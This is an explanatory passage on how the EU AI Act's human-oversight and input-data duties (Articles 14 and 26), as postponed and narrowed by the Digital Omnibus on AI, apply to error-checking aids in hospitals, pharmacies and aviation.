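The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, with the most detailed rules for high-risk systems. Articles 14 and 26 matter most for checking aids. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override their output. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers that control the input data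 must also make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

The duty over input data seems to suit processed input, because the hospital's own staff create much of it. A hospital that routinely gave an adult sepsis model data from children would clearly have a problem. But because "relevant and sufficiently representative" describes the general character of the data, it is less clear that a hospital would breach the duty if a nurse mistyped one child's weight, or if it had no second source that could reveal such errors.

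Human oversight may also add little when the overseer made the mistake. A pharmacist who fills a bottle, sees a green light and has full power to override it could satisfy a formal requirement for oversight, but if she has misread the imprint, she has no reason to override it. Morey and colleagues criticize Article 14 more broadly because it calls for oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's decisions.

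These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from their original dates in August 2026 and August 2027:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
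| Systems that are, or are safety components of, regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If a supplier put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, the new rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged aid after 2028 without these duties, which gives the supplier a reason to postpone a redesign, even one that would add a second source of evidence.

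The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. According to the regulation's introduction, this excludes systems meant only for user assistance, convenience or efficiency. A supplier might therefore describe the same checking software as a way to prevent medication errors or as a way to save time, but the description alone does not determine whether the software is high-risk. The definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, and software that is itself a medical device can be high-risk without being a safety component.

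The European Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements for medical devices if existing product law already gives equal protection. These include the supplier's duty to design for oversight (Article 14) but not a hospital's duty over input data (Article 26). The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details.

Aircraft come under separate aviation law. When the Commission writes new aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, including human oversight. This obligation does not cover the deployer duties in Article 26, which are in a different part of the Act. A take-off calculator that only applies fixed formulas may not count as AI, but entering a wrong weight into it is just as dangerous.

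Suppliers also lack most of the technical standards that set out how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the others.

Organisations that supply or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever the system's risk level. These measures must take into account the staff's training and the setting in which they work. The Omnibus made clear that organisations need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A hospital that uses a checking aid could, as part of these measures, explain which inputs come from staff and which errors the aid therefore cannot catch.
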